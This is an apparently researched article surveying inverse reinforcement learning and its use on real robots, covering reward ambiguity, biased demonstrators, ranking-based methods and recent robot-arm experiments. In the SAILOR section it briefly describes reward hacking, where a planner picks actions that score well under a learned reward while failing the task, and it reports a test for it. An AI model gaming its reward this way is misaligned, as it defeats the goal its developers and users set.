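If the learner may choose the tasks, it can find the person's preferences by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose the person's penalty for passing the laptop is between 0 and 8. The developer offers a bonus of 4 for passing it. If the person accepts, the penalty is at most 4, and the next offer is 2. Otherwise the next offer is 6. Ten tasks narrow the range to less than 0.01. Amin and colleagues design the tasks so that one demonstration halves the range for every state at once, and the number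 of demonstrations therefore doesn't grow with the number of states. The method assumes the person always chooses optimally, because one careless choice would make the learner search the wrong half.

In their second setting, the tasks arrive in any order, even a deliberately unhelpful one. The learner proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates only if the proposal is clearly worse than what they would have done. Each such mistake rules out a large part of the remaining rewards. For d unknown weights and a tolerated loss of ε, the number of mistakes is at most

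2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

With two weights and a tolerance of 0.1 on Amin and colleagues' scale, that comes to 48 mistakes, however many tasks follow. If the same task comes up every day, the learner never identifies the reward, but it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes.

Developers can rarely invent any task they like, but they may have a few rooms, objects or road surfaces to choose from. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case that lets the learner decide where the expert should demonstrate next.

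1. Ask for demonstrations in each available environment in turn until the reward estimate is roughly right.
2. For each environment, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour there would respond to changes in the reward that the existing data leave uncertain.
3. Ask for the next demonstration where this response is greatest, update the estimate and repeat.

In the first room of the rug example, raising the laptop's penalty and lowering the rug's by the same amount does not change behaviour, so that room scores zero for this uncertainty. The second room scores highly, so the method selects it for a demonstration.

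After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in the worst available environment falls in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. In the long run, this rate doesn't depend on the number of available environments. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. In a new environment, some error may remain however many demonstrations are collected, because two features that occur separately there may always occur together in the available environments.

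Like Abbeel and Ng, Villin and colleagues assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. They prove that if the expert falls short of this, the extra loss is proportional to the shortfall.

### Noise that isn't random

The exponential rule in Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL describes a person whom many papers call "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational". It allows for mistakes, but assumes that they occur independently from one choice to the next and that those losing a lot of reward are rare.

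People also make mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the person in the cup example would give up 5 units of reward, not 2.08, to avoid one step beside the laptop, but doesn't notice the laptop on 11% of trips. On those trips, the person usually takes the short route.

| | Route A | Route B | Route C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trips when the person notices the laptop (89%) | 0% | 89% | 11% |
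| Trips when the person doesn't notice it (11%) | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| All trips | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The overall frequencies are the same as before, so the standard model again infers 2.08. More recordings make it more certain of this figure.

In the original room the error is harmless, since route B is best with either penalty. But suppose that in a new room the robot must choose between one step beside the laptop and a detour of three extra steps, which lower its total reward by 3.12. With the inferred penalty, the robot passes the laptop, even though the true penalty makes the detour the better choice.

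In the 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe this as a general weakness. Machine learning is good at predicting things it can observe, such as a person's next action. The person's values are a hidden quantity in the model, and good predictions don't guarantee that the model has inferred them correctly. The inferred values may be wrong because the person lacked information the robot has, or was following a long plan that the robot saw only part of.

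In their 2023 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied how wrong a behavioural model can be before it leads to a wrong conclusion. They showed that if the person's most frequent action in every state is also the best one, the reward inferred with the noisily rational model still leads to optimal behaviour in that environment, whatever the exact pattern of mistakes. The inattentive person meets this condition, which is why the robot still takes route B.

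The tolerance is limited to that environment and to that kind of error. Skalse and Abate also prove that the standard models aren't robust if the learner has the wrong discount factor or dynamics. In a 2024 follow-up, they find that even mild errors in the behavioural model can make the distance between the inferred reward and the true one very large. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both this problem and the ambiguity of rewards.

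### Can simplicity separate goals from biases?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that we couldn't infer both a person's goal and their mistakes from behaviour alone, even if we knew what the person would do in every situation.

One model of human behavior divides a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner could output that policy regardless of the reward it is given.

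Suppose the person with the cup always takes route B. At least four explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot does if it maximizes this reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational: picks the highest total | −1 for each step, −2 more beside the laptop | Takes B |
| Indifferent: outputs "take B" for any reward | 0 everywhere | Has no preference |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for any other | Repeats the person's actions |
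| Anti-rational: picks the lowest total | +1 for each step, +2 more beside the laptop | Takes A or C |

The greedy planner's reward is the same one that Lazzati and Metelli obtain by averaging the feasible set for an optimal expert.

This ambiguity can lead the robot to choose a bad policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, if every reward is possible, any policy the robot chooses could be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

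When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that the last three kinds of explanation are among the simplest. A realistic account of a human being would need a long list of particular biases, while the degenerate explanations need only the policy and a few extra symbols. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a realistic account also adds very little to its length.

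Observing the person in more rooms rules out a table of their choices as the shortest explanation, because a table for a thousand rooms is longer than a planner with two penalties. But it may not rule out other degenerate explanations. The shortest program for the thousand choices may be "run the rational planner with penalties of 1 and 2", and the indifferent planner can contain that program. It ignores the reward it receives and runs the program instead, which takes only a few more characters.

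Those few extra characters may be enough to separate the explanations. A common way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so two extra characters of eight bits each make it about 65,000 times less likely. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that complexity depends on the programming language, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. In the anti-rational case, there may be no extra characters at all. For example, the instruction "choose the route with the smallest value of steps + 2 × steps beside the laptop" could describe someone who dislikes the laptop route and avoids it, or someone who loves that route and always fails to take it. Both accounts predict the same choices in every room, and both use the same program, so neither is simpler.

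The argument therefore holds for a learner that has only observed behaviour and a bias towards short programs. Including speech doesn't solve the problem, since saying "I don't want coffee on my laptop" is another action, which an anti-rational person might take because they do want coffee on it.

Every practical IRL method assumes something about how people's actions relate to their goals. The noisily rational model, for example, assumes that people tend to choose actions that get them what they want, which rules out the anti-rational explanation that they consistently act against their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises "normative assumptions". They agree that current methods can do well on well-specified problems. They also note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, so people must share many of these assumptions.

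A few obvious assumptions may be enough for a cup and a laptop, but the goal is harder to recover when behaviour could be either a slip or a preference. Observing more rooms can distinguish the inattentive person from the one with a penalty of 2.08. In the room with the three-step detour, the inattentive person would pass the laptop on about 22% of trips, and the other on about 74%. But no number of rooms can establish whether the 11% of trips were lapses of attention or a taste for an occasional short cut. The robot will correct those trips if it treats them as lapses and reproduce them if it treats them as a taste.

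### Learning the biases

Some researchers build particular biases into the model. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work in which Evans and colleagues infer a person's preferences together with short-sighted planning or inconsistent discounting. This works if the developer has thought of the right bias.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid that requirement in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, including its biases, and then used it to infer rewards. To get around the impossibility result, they had to assume either that the reward was known in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

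In simulation, learning the expert's planner could infer rewards more accurately than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was a less accurate planner than an exact algorithm, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The paper concludes that, for the foreseeable future, learners will need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference*, studied how much it helps a learner to know a person's biases. They simulated people with different biases by changing the equation that defines optimal planning. When the learner treated a systematically biased person as just noisy, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. But a learner with the right model of the bias could learn more from the biased person than from a perfectly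 rational one.

For example, suppose the rug lies one step before the laptop on route A. A person who considers the whole route reveals only the sum of the two penalties. A person who looks just one step ahead reacts to the rug and not to the laptop. If the robot correctly models the person as short-sighted, it can infer the rug's penalty separately. If it models the person as far-sighted, it will infer the wrong total from the same choices.

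### Rankings instead of perfect demonstrations

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learn a reward from judgments of demonstrations in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their method, T-REX, receives a set of imperfect demonstrations ranked from worst to best, without the actions. It trains a network to give each state a reward so that better-ranked demonstrations get higher totals. If two demonstrations have totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the model's probability that the second is better is

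exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Training adjusts the reward function to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that earns a high total reward under this function.

Suppose the person with the cup ranks route B above C and C above A. The first comparison implies that steps carry a penalty. The second implies that two steps beside the laptop carry a larger penalty than four ordinary steps. If the robot then finds a five-step route away from the laptop, it will rank that route above every route the person demonstrated. Matching the person's averages would give a learner no basis for this ranking.

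T-REX often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration on several Atari games and simulated walking tasks, and it tolerated some errors in the rankings. These are good results for outperforming a demonstrator, but the tasks had known scores, which the researchers could use to rank the demonstrations accurately.

Rankings work because the developer assumes that a person's judgments are closer to the goal than their performance, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Rankings also contain different information from demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between short pieces of behaviour determine the reward of every possible move, provided that people's errors follow the assumed formula exactly. Even the ambiguity from potential-based shaping then disappears. Comparisons between complete attempts leave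 some of that ambiguity, and no ranking of trips in the first room can separate the rug's effect on the reward from the laptop's, because the two always appear together.

### The person as a teacher

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person being observed behaves as if nobody were learning from their behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption and describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does better by finding out what the person wants, so the person has a reason to make that easy.

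In their example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items. The robot watches and can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | The person prefers staples | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.9 |
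| One of each | 1.00 | The person values both about equally | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Two staples are the better choice for someone working alone, but one of each is better when an assistant is watching. The best demonstration for teaching a task can therefore differ from the best way to do it, and a robot that expects expert performance would misread such a demonstration.

A person who knew that the robot was confused about the rug could use the same idea by carrying the cup across a corner of the rug while staying well away from the laptop. This route might be pointless for delivering the cup, but it would separate two penalties that a thousand ordinary trips leave mixed together. Villin and colleagues' method applies this idea to environments, whereas here the person chooses which demonstration to give.

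The game also needs a behavioural model, and a more demanding one. The robot has to know that the person is teaching and how they teach, and the person has to predict what the robot will conclude. If someone who isn't teaching steps on the rug by accident, a robot that expects a lesson may conclude that the rug doesn't matter.

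## How well has reward inference worked on robots?

Researchers were testing inferred rewards on real machines by 2006, two years after Abbeel and Ng published their feature-matching algorithm. In early projects, people still specified much of each system by hand, sometimes including the reward.

### Helicopters, legged robots and a pouring arm

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes a model helicopter that flew four aerobatic manoeuvres on its own. Its reward was a weighted sum of 24 features, such as the squared distance from the target path and the squared change in the control inputs. To set the weights, the team recorded a pilot and ran the feature-matching algorithm, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. The cup example shows how this can happen, since its first-round weights rewarded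 long routes.

The team therefore applied the idea of inverse reinforcement learning by hand instead of using the algorithm. They compared the helicopter's autonomous flight with the pilot's, then raised or lowered the reward weights of the features that differed most. For example, the helicopter oscillated during autonomous flips but not during the pilot's, so they increased the penalty for changing the control inputs.

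The dynamics model came from recordings of the pilot, and the one for flips needed only five minutes of flying. In one manoeuvre, the helicopter flew sideways in a circle with its tail towards the centre. Its typical position error was 1.5 metres over twelve circuits, which expert pilots can match for one or two circuits at most. The helicopter outperformed people here, but engineers had specified the circle and set the weights themselves.

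Later projects learned more from the demonstrations. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* derives the dynamics model, the target trajectories and the reward parameters from them. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) report that their helicopter could also fly "chaos", reputedly the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, after the expert had demonstrated only flips in place.

One difficulty with legged robots was getting a demonstration at all. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng (2007) point out that even an expert can't easily choose the best foothold for every step across extreme terrain. Their quadruped learned from isolated pieces of advice at different levels of the task. In *Optimization And Learning For Rough Terrain Legged Locomotion*, Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues (2011) report that a simple form of inverse optimal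 control greatly reduced the work of tuning the cost function for LittleDog, a small four-legged robot. Their system also relied on a planner, reflexes and feedback control.

For off-road navigation, Nathan Ratliff, David Silver and Drew Bagnell likewise inferred only the cost of crossing the ground, while engineers supplied the terrain features and the planner.

Guided cost learning required less work from engineers. On a PR2, a two-armed research robot, it learned both the cost and the dynamics, but it still relied on a separate network to process the camera images.

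### MPAIL2

Han and colleagues removed most of this remaining help. Their system, MPAIL2 (Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning 2), starts without any trained networks, simulator or hand-written reward. It receives the robot's camera and joint-sensor recordings from a demonstration, but not the actions. It therefore directly tests whether IRL can learn without recorded actions and learn to recover from mistakes without an expert available, two of its claimed advantages.

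MPAIL2 trains five main parts together:

- The encoder turns two small camera images and the joint readings into a list of 512 numbers, called the latent state z.
- The latent dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
- The reward network gives a score r(z, z′) to each move from one latent state to the next.
- The value network estimates the total reward that will follow an action.
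- A policy network suggests short sequences of actions to a planner, which makes the final choice.

The reward network adjusts its scores to increase this difference:

average r(z, z′) in the demonstrations − average r(z, z′) in the robot's own attempts

No action appears in the formula, so the demonstrations don't need to contain any. Like DAC, MPAIL2 also uses a gradient penalty.

The planner chooses each movement as follows:

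1. It samples 512 plans of seven actions each. About 5% come from the policy network, and the rest are random variations on the planner's current best guess.
2. For each plan, the dynamics network predicts the next seven latent states. The plan's score is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇ + γ⁷q, where r₁ to r₇ are the predicted rewards, q is the estimated value of what follows, and γ is 0.99.
3. The planner averages the 64 best plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and samples new plans around that average.
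4. After five rounds, the robot carries out the first action, takes new camera images and plans again.

In the pushing task, the arm acts about ten times a second, so a plan covers roughly 0.7 seconds. The value network has to account for everything after that.

The encoder learns only from predicting what happens next. In simulation, Han and colleagues tested letting the reward and value networks change the encoder too. In four of five runs, the latent states of all the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of the training. The reward network then couldn't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

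### Three tasks on two real arms

A Franka arm had to push a block past a line and put a mug on a plate. A Kinova arm had to pick up a block and put it down past a line. An operator controlled the arms remotely to record 10 demonstrations each for pushing and pick-and-place, and 15 for placing the mug.

Han and colleagues compared MPAIL2 with a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations and with RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), which learns from both the demonstrations and its own trials. Both alternatives received the recorded actions, and RLPD also received a reward. The reward for pushing was hand-written and based on distances, while the reward for the other tasks was based on an operator's labels.

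The study included more than 96 training runs on the real arms. The researchers trained each method three times per task, using different random seeds, and evaluated success over 50 trials per task.

| Task | MPAIL2, best checkpoint | MPAIL2, final checkpoint | MPAIL2 without the planner, best checkpoint | Cloned diffusion policy | RLPD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block pushing | 100% | 62% | 64% | 94% | 0% |
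| Pick-and-place | 82% | 68% | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| Mug on plate | 55% | 35% | 4% | 34% | 0% |

The pick-and-place result took less than 40 minutes of training, including resets and computation. Both the planner and the dynamics network contributed a lot. Without the planner, success fell sharply on every task. Without either, the method is close to DAC, and it never succeeded on the real arms.

The cloned policy's failures at pick-and-place look like the compounding errors that theory predicts. It often missed the block and then finished the motion with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did much the same in its first few minutes. After about ten minutes, it began to go back and retry the grasp, although nobody had labelled the miss as a failure or supplied a correction. Han and colleagues saw these retries but don't give a count. Still, the gap between 82% and 12% suggests that they mattered.

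### Best and final checkpoints

The best-checkpoint figures depend on a choice made after training. Han and colleagues saved a checkpoint every ten attempts, tested them, and used the success labels to pick the best. A robot in a house would have no such labels unless somebody tested it repeatedly. The cloned policy has only one figure for each of the three tasks.

With the final checkpoints instead of the best ones, MPAIL2 is far ahead of cloning at pick-and-place (68% against 12%), about level on the mug task (35% against 34%), and clearly worse at pushing (62% against 94%). Its best-checkpoint lead on the mug task is also uncertain, since the standard deviation across runs was 15 percentage points for MPAIL2 and 12 for the cloned policy. The evidence that reward inference beats cloning on these arms therefore comes mainly from pick-and-place.

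Some of the late decline may be fixable. In simulated pushing, Han and colleagues tested the same checkpoints with the planner in control and with the policy network acting alone. After 100 rounds of training, the planner succeeded 48% of the time and the policy 22%. After 500 rounds, the planner was down to 34% and the policy had reached 63%. The reward hadn't become less accurate, so they attribute the reversal to the planner, whose averaged plan had drifted from the best plan it had sampled. They suggest switching control to the policy late in training, but a robot would still need a way to detect when to switch.

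RLPD's 0% may also reflect the study's conditions. Han and colleagues gave every method the same small amount of practice, and RLPD rarely or never touched the block in the pick-and-place task. Doubling its practice on the pushing task brought no improvement. But earlier successes with RLPD on real robots nearly always used pretrained vision networks, which no method in this study had. In simulated pushing, where RLPD received the block's position as numbers instead of images, it reached 60%, compared with 88% for MPAIL2. Han and colleagues say that their comparison concerns learning from little practice, and that RLPD might do better with more.

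MPAIL2 still needed a person's help while it practiced. The best pick-and-place checkpoints came after about 140 attempts on average, and an operator put the block back by hand between attempts. In the same 40 minutes, the operator could have recorded many more than ten demonstrations. The study doesn't include a cloned policy trained on that many demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether supervising practice or recording more demonstrations is the better use of an operator's time.

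### New directions and video

In another experiment, the arms had to push or place the block in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues compared training from scratch with training that started from networks already trained for the original direction.

| New task | Starting point | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the other way | From scratch | 88% | 80% |
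| Pushing the other way | Earlier networks | 90% | 64% |
| Placing the other way | From scratch | 53% | 43% |
| Placing the other way | Earlier networks | 94% | 47% |

Starting from the earlier networks, the robot reached its best pushing performance in about 20 minutes instead of 50. But the final pushing checkpoint was worse than the one trained from scratch, and the large advantage in pick-and-place had nearly disappeared by the end of training.

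The robot learned a new reward for the new direction, so this isn't the kind of transfer Ng and Russell had in mind when they called a reward function transferable. Han and colleagues got about the same benefit from carrying over only the encoder and the dynamics network as from carrying over everything. The useful knowledge was apparently how to recognize a block and predict its movement, which doesn't depend on the reward.

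MPAIL2 was also tested on pushing, using video-only demonstrations from a camera fixed to the table. It reached 63% at its best checkpoint and 59% at its last, while a behavior-cloned policy that also had the recorded actions reached 26%. This supports the claim that IRL can work without recorded actions, but the video showed the robot arm, not a person's hand.

A simulated experiment suggests a reason to prefer rewards that ignore actions. Han and colleagues trained one reward on observed changes and another on states and actions. Late in training, the first reward's ranking of the robot's attempts still had a correlation of 0.27 with their true quality. The second's had a correlation of zero, presumably because the robot's actions had become too similar to the expert's to separate good attempts from bad ones. On this task, however, the two rewards led to about the same number of successes.

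It is harder to tell whether the reward network learned the goal of the task. On real pushing attempts that it hadn't trained on, it gave higher average scores when the block ended up closer to the target. But untrained, randomly weighted networks produced correlations of similar strength, though their direction was partly random, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. After training, the direction was right every time. That helps the robot choose a plan, but it is weak evidence that the network represents what the expert wanted.

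All the tasks were short and took place on a table, and the images were 64 by 64 pixels. The ten pick-and-place demonstrations averaged about 100 steps. Longer tasks would be harder for the learned model to predict. In one pushing run on a real robot, the error in its predicted rewards grew from 7% of their normal variation one step ahead to 43% seven steps ahead.

### Practice or more demonstrations

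In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025) tested in simulation whether additional demonstrations would work as well as practice. Their system, SAILOR, starts from a cloned diffusion policy and learns to correct it. They call this approach "learning to search" because the robot learns what it needs for planning, not only which action to take. The phrase comes from the title of a 2009 paper by Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell.

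At each step, the cloned policy proposes eight actions. A planner similar to MPAIL2's tries out small corrections Δ, so that each action becomes

a = a_cloned + Δ

The method predicts the outcome of each corrected plan with a learned dynamics model and scores the predicted states with a learned reward. As in MPAIL2, the reward network trains on the difference between the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan, then replans.

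Training has three parts:

1. The cloned policy makes some attempts at the task, using about 20% of the allowed practice. The dynamics, reward and value networks train on these attempts and the demonstrations.
2. The whole system, including the planner, makes further attempts, and the networks keep training on the growing collection.
3. From time to time, the planner labels recent observations with its corrected actions, and the cloned policy retrains on those labels.

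The third part is a DAgger update with the planner in the expert's place, so no person has to provide the labels.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, ranging from opening a door to poking a cube with a tool. They ran each method with three seeds and measured success over 50 attempts. SAILOR beat the diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations on every task, and the gaps were especially large when there were few demonstrations.

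They then gave the diffusion policy five to ten times as many demonstrations as SAILOR had. Its success levelled off after about 100, and even with 200 it didn't catch up. This is better evidence for learning recoveries through practice than a comparison on equal demonstrations, because developers who use cloning would normally collect extra data. However, the added demonstrations were all the same kind of expert recording. A set chosen to include recoveries, like ALVINN's shifted images or DAgger's corrections, might have helped more.

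Planning inside a learned model also reduced the practice needed. An IRL method that updated the diffusion policy directly, without such a model, didn't match SAILOR even with five times as many interactions.

A planner can find actions that score well under a learned reward but fail at the task, which is known as reward hacking. A wider search gives it more opportunities to do so. Jain and colleagues let SAILOR's planner consider up to eight times as many plans as it had during training, and its success rate didn't fall. The reward also detected small failures in individual attempts, such as a tool that narrowly missed its hook after a successful grasp.

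All 12 tasks ran in a simulator. On a real arm, a person might spend as long supervising practice and resetting the task as recording the extra demonstrations. SAILOR also needs recorded actions for its initial policy, so its results don't show whether a robot can learn from observations alone.

### A reward written as a program

Two further studies from 2026 infer rewards from demonstrations in a looser sense. They assume that a successful demonstration makes steady progress and train a function to measure that progress, rather than looking for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal.

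*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents FLORA, which learns the progress measure as a short computer program from five demonstrations of a task.

1. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions and records their positions relative to the object. This removes colours, backgrounds and most effects of the camera's position.
2. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and labels each demonstration with them.
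3. A language model writes several programs that turn the tracked points into a progress score φ.
4. An optimizer adjusts the numbers in each program, such as distance thresholds, to fit three of the demonstrations.
5. The system checks how well each program identifies the stages and whether φ rises steadily, including on the other two demonstrations. The language model studies the best programs, revises them, and the process returns to step 4.

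The robot then practises with a reward that combines a success signal, the change in progress γφ(s′) − φ(s), and a similar term for milestones. The milestone term preserves credit for partial progress. Without it, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment could earn almost the same total reward as one that never picked it up.

The progress terms are potential-based shaping, so they don't change which policy is optimal. This protects the robot from a badly written program, but it also means the inferred part can't contain the goal. A separate classifier detects whether the robot has succeeded, and the progress score only helps the robot learn faster. The study therefore can't show that a robot could infer a person's goal.

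Xu and colleagues tested FLORA on three tasks with a real Franka arm. They compared it with the success signal alone and with ReWiND, a visual reward model trained on a large collection of robot data and the same five demonstrations. The table gives successes out of 20.

| Task | Training time | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a box | 20 minutes | 0 | 8 | 20 |
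| Opening a box | 60 minutes | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Inserting a peg | 60 minutes | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 20 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unscrewing a bulb | 60 minutes | 0 | 0 | 9 |

On the first two tasks, FLORA learned faster, but ReWiND had caught up by 40 minutes. On the bulb task, only FLORA had any success within an hour. All three versions used RLPD as their learning algorithm, so RLPD's 0% in Han and colleagues' study doesn't mean it can't learn on a real arm. The results depend heavily on the reward and the rest of the set-up.

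Xu and colleagues also used the box task to test directly whether an inferred reward carries over to new conditions. They kept the program unchanged and trained a new policy for 30 minutes in each of five variations.

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box shifted by up to 5 cm | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box shifted by up to 10 cm | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 15 |
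| A different box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Another different box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

These are strong results for a reward learned from five demonstrations. The boxes differed in colour, texture and size but had the same kind of hinge, so the task's structure stayed the same. Much of the transfer also came from choices people had made beforehand. A person identified the relevant objects once per type of task, which took about a minute, and the tracking software discarded the appearance of everything else.

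The form of the reward also mattered in simulated tests. Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same tracked points. The network followed the progress of successful attempts slightly better, but ranked good, partial and random attempts less accurately, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.80. This fits the theoretical argument that a small family of rewards reduces the data needed, provided the family suits the task.

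Five demonstrations were enough only if they were varied. In a simulated lever-pulling task, restricting them to an eighth of the usual range of positions cut the ranking correlation at new positions from 0.92 to 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.13 when all five demonstrations were noisy, but the method tolerated three noisy ones out of five.

The assumption of steady progress also causes problems. If a peg jams, the robot has to pull it back before trying again, but FLORA's progress term gives a negative reward for pulling back. The program may favour the expert's order of steps, even when another order would work just as well. Finding the program takes one to eight hours of computing per task.

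### A reward from touch

A camera often can't show whether a gripper has a firm hold on an object. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from touch sensors on the gripper's two fingers. The sensors record how the contact surface deforms, and a network estimates from these readings how much of the task is complete. The network is trained to output t/T at step t of a successful demonstration with T steps, and zero at every step of a failed one. It also trains on successful recordings played forwards and then backwards, so that it learns to lower its estimate when progress is lost.

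Wu and colleagues trained the touch reward for a small real arm on 40 successful and 40 failed demonstrations, all with the object in one position. They then recorded another 90 successes and 90 failures with the object in different positions, and a person labelled each recording as a success or a failure. They trained policies on this fixed set by offline reinforcement learning, without further practice, and compared policies that used only the labels as reward with policies that also used the touch reward.

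The arm picked up a cube 37% of the time with the labels alone, and 97% of the time, averaged over three seeds, when the touch reward was added. In a second task, the touch reward raised the success rate for picking up a peg by 45 percentage points, and for inserting it by 10. The inferred reward therefore improved reinforcement learning, but Wu and colleagues didn't compare these results with a policy cloned from the 90 successful recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the inferred reward works better than copying.

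It does support the claim that a reward can carry over to situations outside the demonstrations, because the reward was learned with objects in different positions from those used for the policies. Touch suits this because a firm grip produces similar readings wherever the object is. In simulation, a visual reward separated successes from failures by about 0.5 at familiar positions, but by only 0.1 at new ones. It also stopped rising once the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was finished. A touch reward learned from placing a box also helped a robot learn to place a can.

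In the simulated tasks, practising with the touch reward raised the robot's success at threading a nut from 34% to 56%. Training that reward took 200 successful and 800 failed demonstrations, compared with five for FLORA. At every step, the robot receives the full progress estimate as its reward, rather than only the change in it, so in principle it could collect reward by staying close to the end of a task. FLORA's shaping formula is designed to prevent this.

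The touch reward also ignores the absolute strength of a grip, which a person might care about. To help the reward work with different objects, Wu and colleagues divide all the readings in an attempt by the largest one, so doubling every reading does not change the network's input. The network can learn that a cup should be held firmly before it is lifted, but not that a paper cup needs a lighter grip than a mug.

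## What do robot developers now do after imitation learning?

Developers of general-purpose robots in 2025 and 2026 usually begin with behaviour cloning, training a large vision-language-action model on demonstrations of many tasks. They then let the robot practise the tasks it does badly. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Imitation* that developers need this second stage because behaviour cloning trains a robot to copy examples, so it can't make use of failed attempts and each improvement takes more demonstrations. *Beyond Imitation* describes reinforcement learning on the cloned policy as the field's main response to this problem.

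Developers mostly get the reward for reinforcement learning from a person's judgement of whether an attempt succeeded, or from a model trained on videos of many robots. Neither method is IRL in the strict sense, which means finding a reward that makes one expert's behaviour optimal.

### A success detector and a person at the controls

HIL-SERL doesn't start from a large cloned policy, but it combines demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning in a way that later systems also use. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure for each new task. (*Science Robotics* published the work in 2025.)

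1. A person steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images. Its output is the reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over briefly and then returns control.
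4. RLPD, the reinforcement learning algorithm, trains on equal shares of two collections. One contains the demonstrations and corrections, and the other contains what happened during practice.

The person intervenes as in HG-DAgger, but the policy doesn't have to copy the corrections. The corrections show the robot states and actions it might not have found alone, and the reward determines how useful they were. Luo and colleagues advise keeping corrections short, because if the person repeatedly takes over for long stretches that end in success, the value function overestimates how well the robot is doing, and training can become unstable.

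They compared the system with policies cloned from the same number of human episodes. The table shows five of the tasks and the average over all the tasks.

| Task | Practice | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, cloning | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
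| Fitting a car dashboard | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average over all tasks | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

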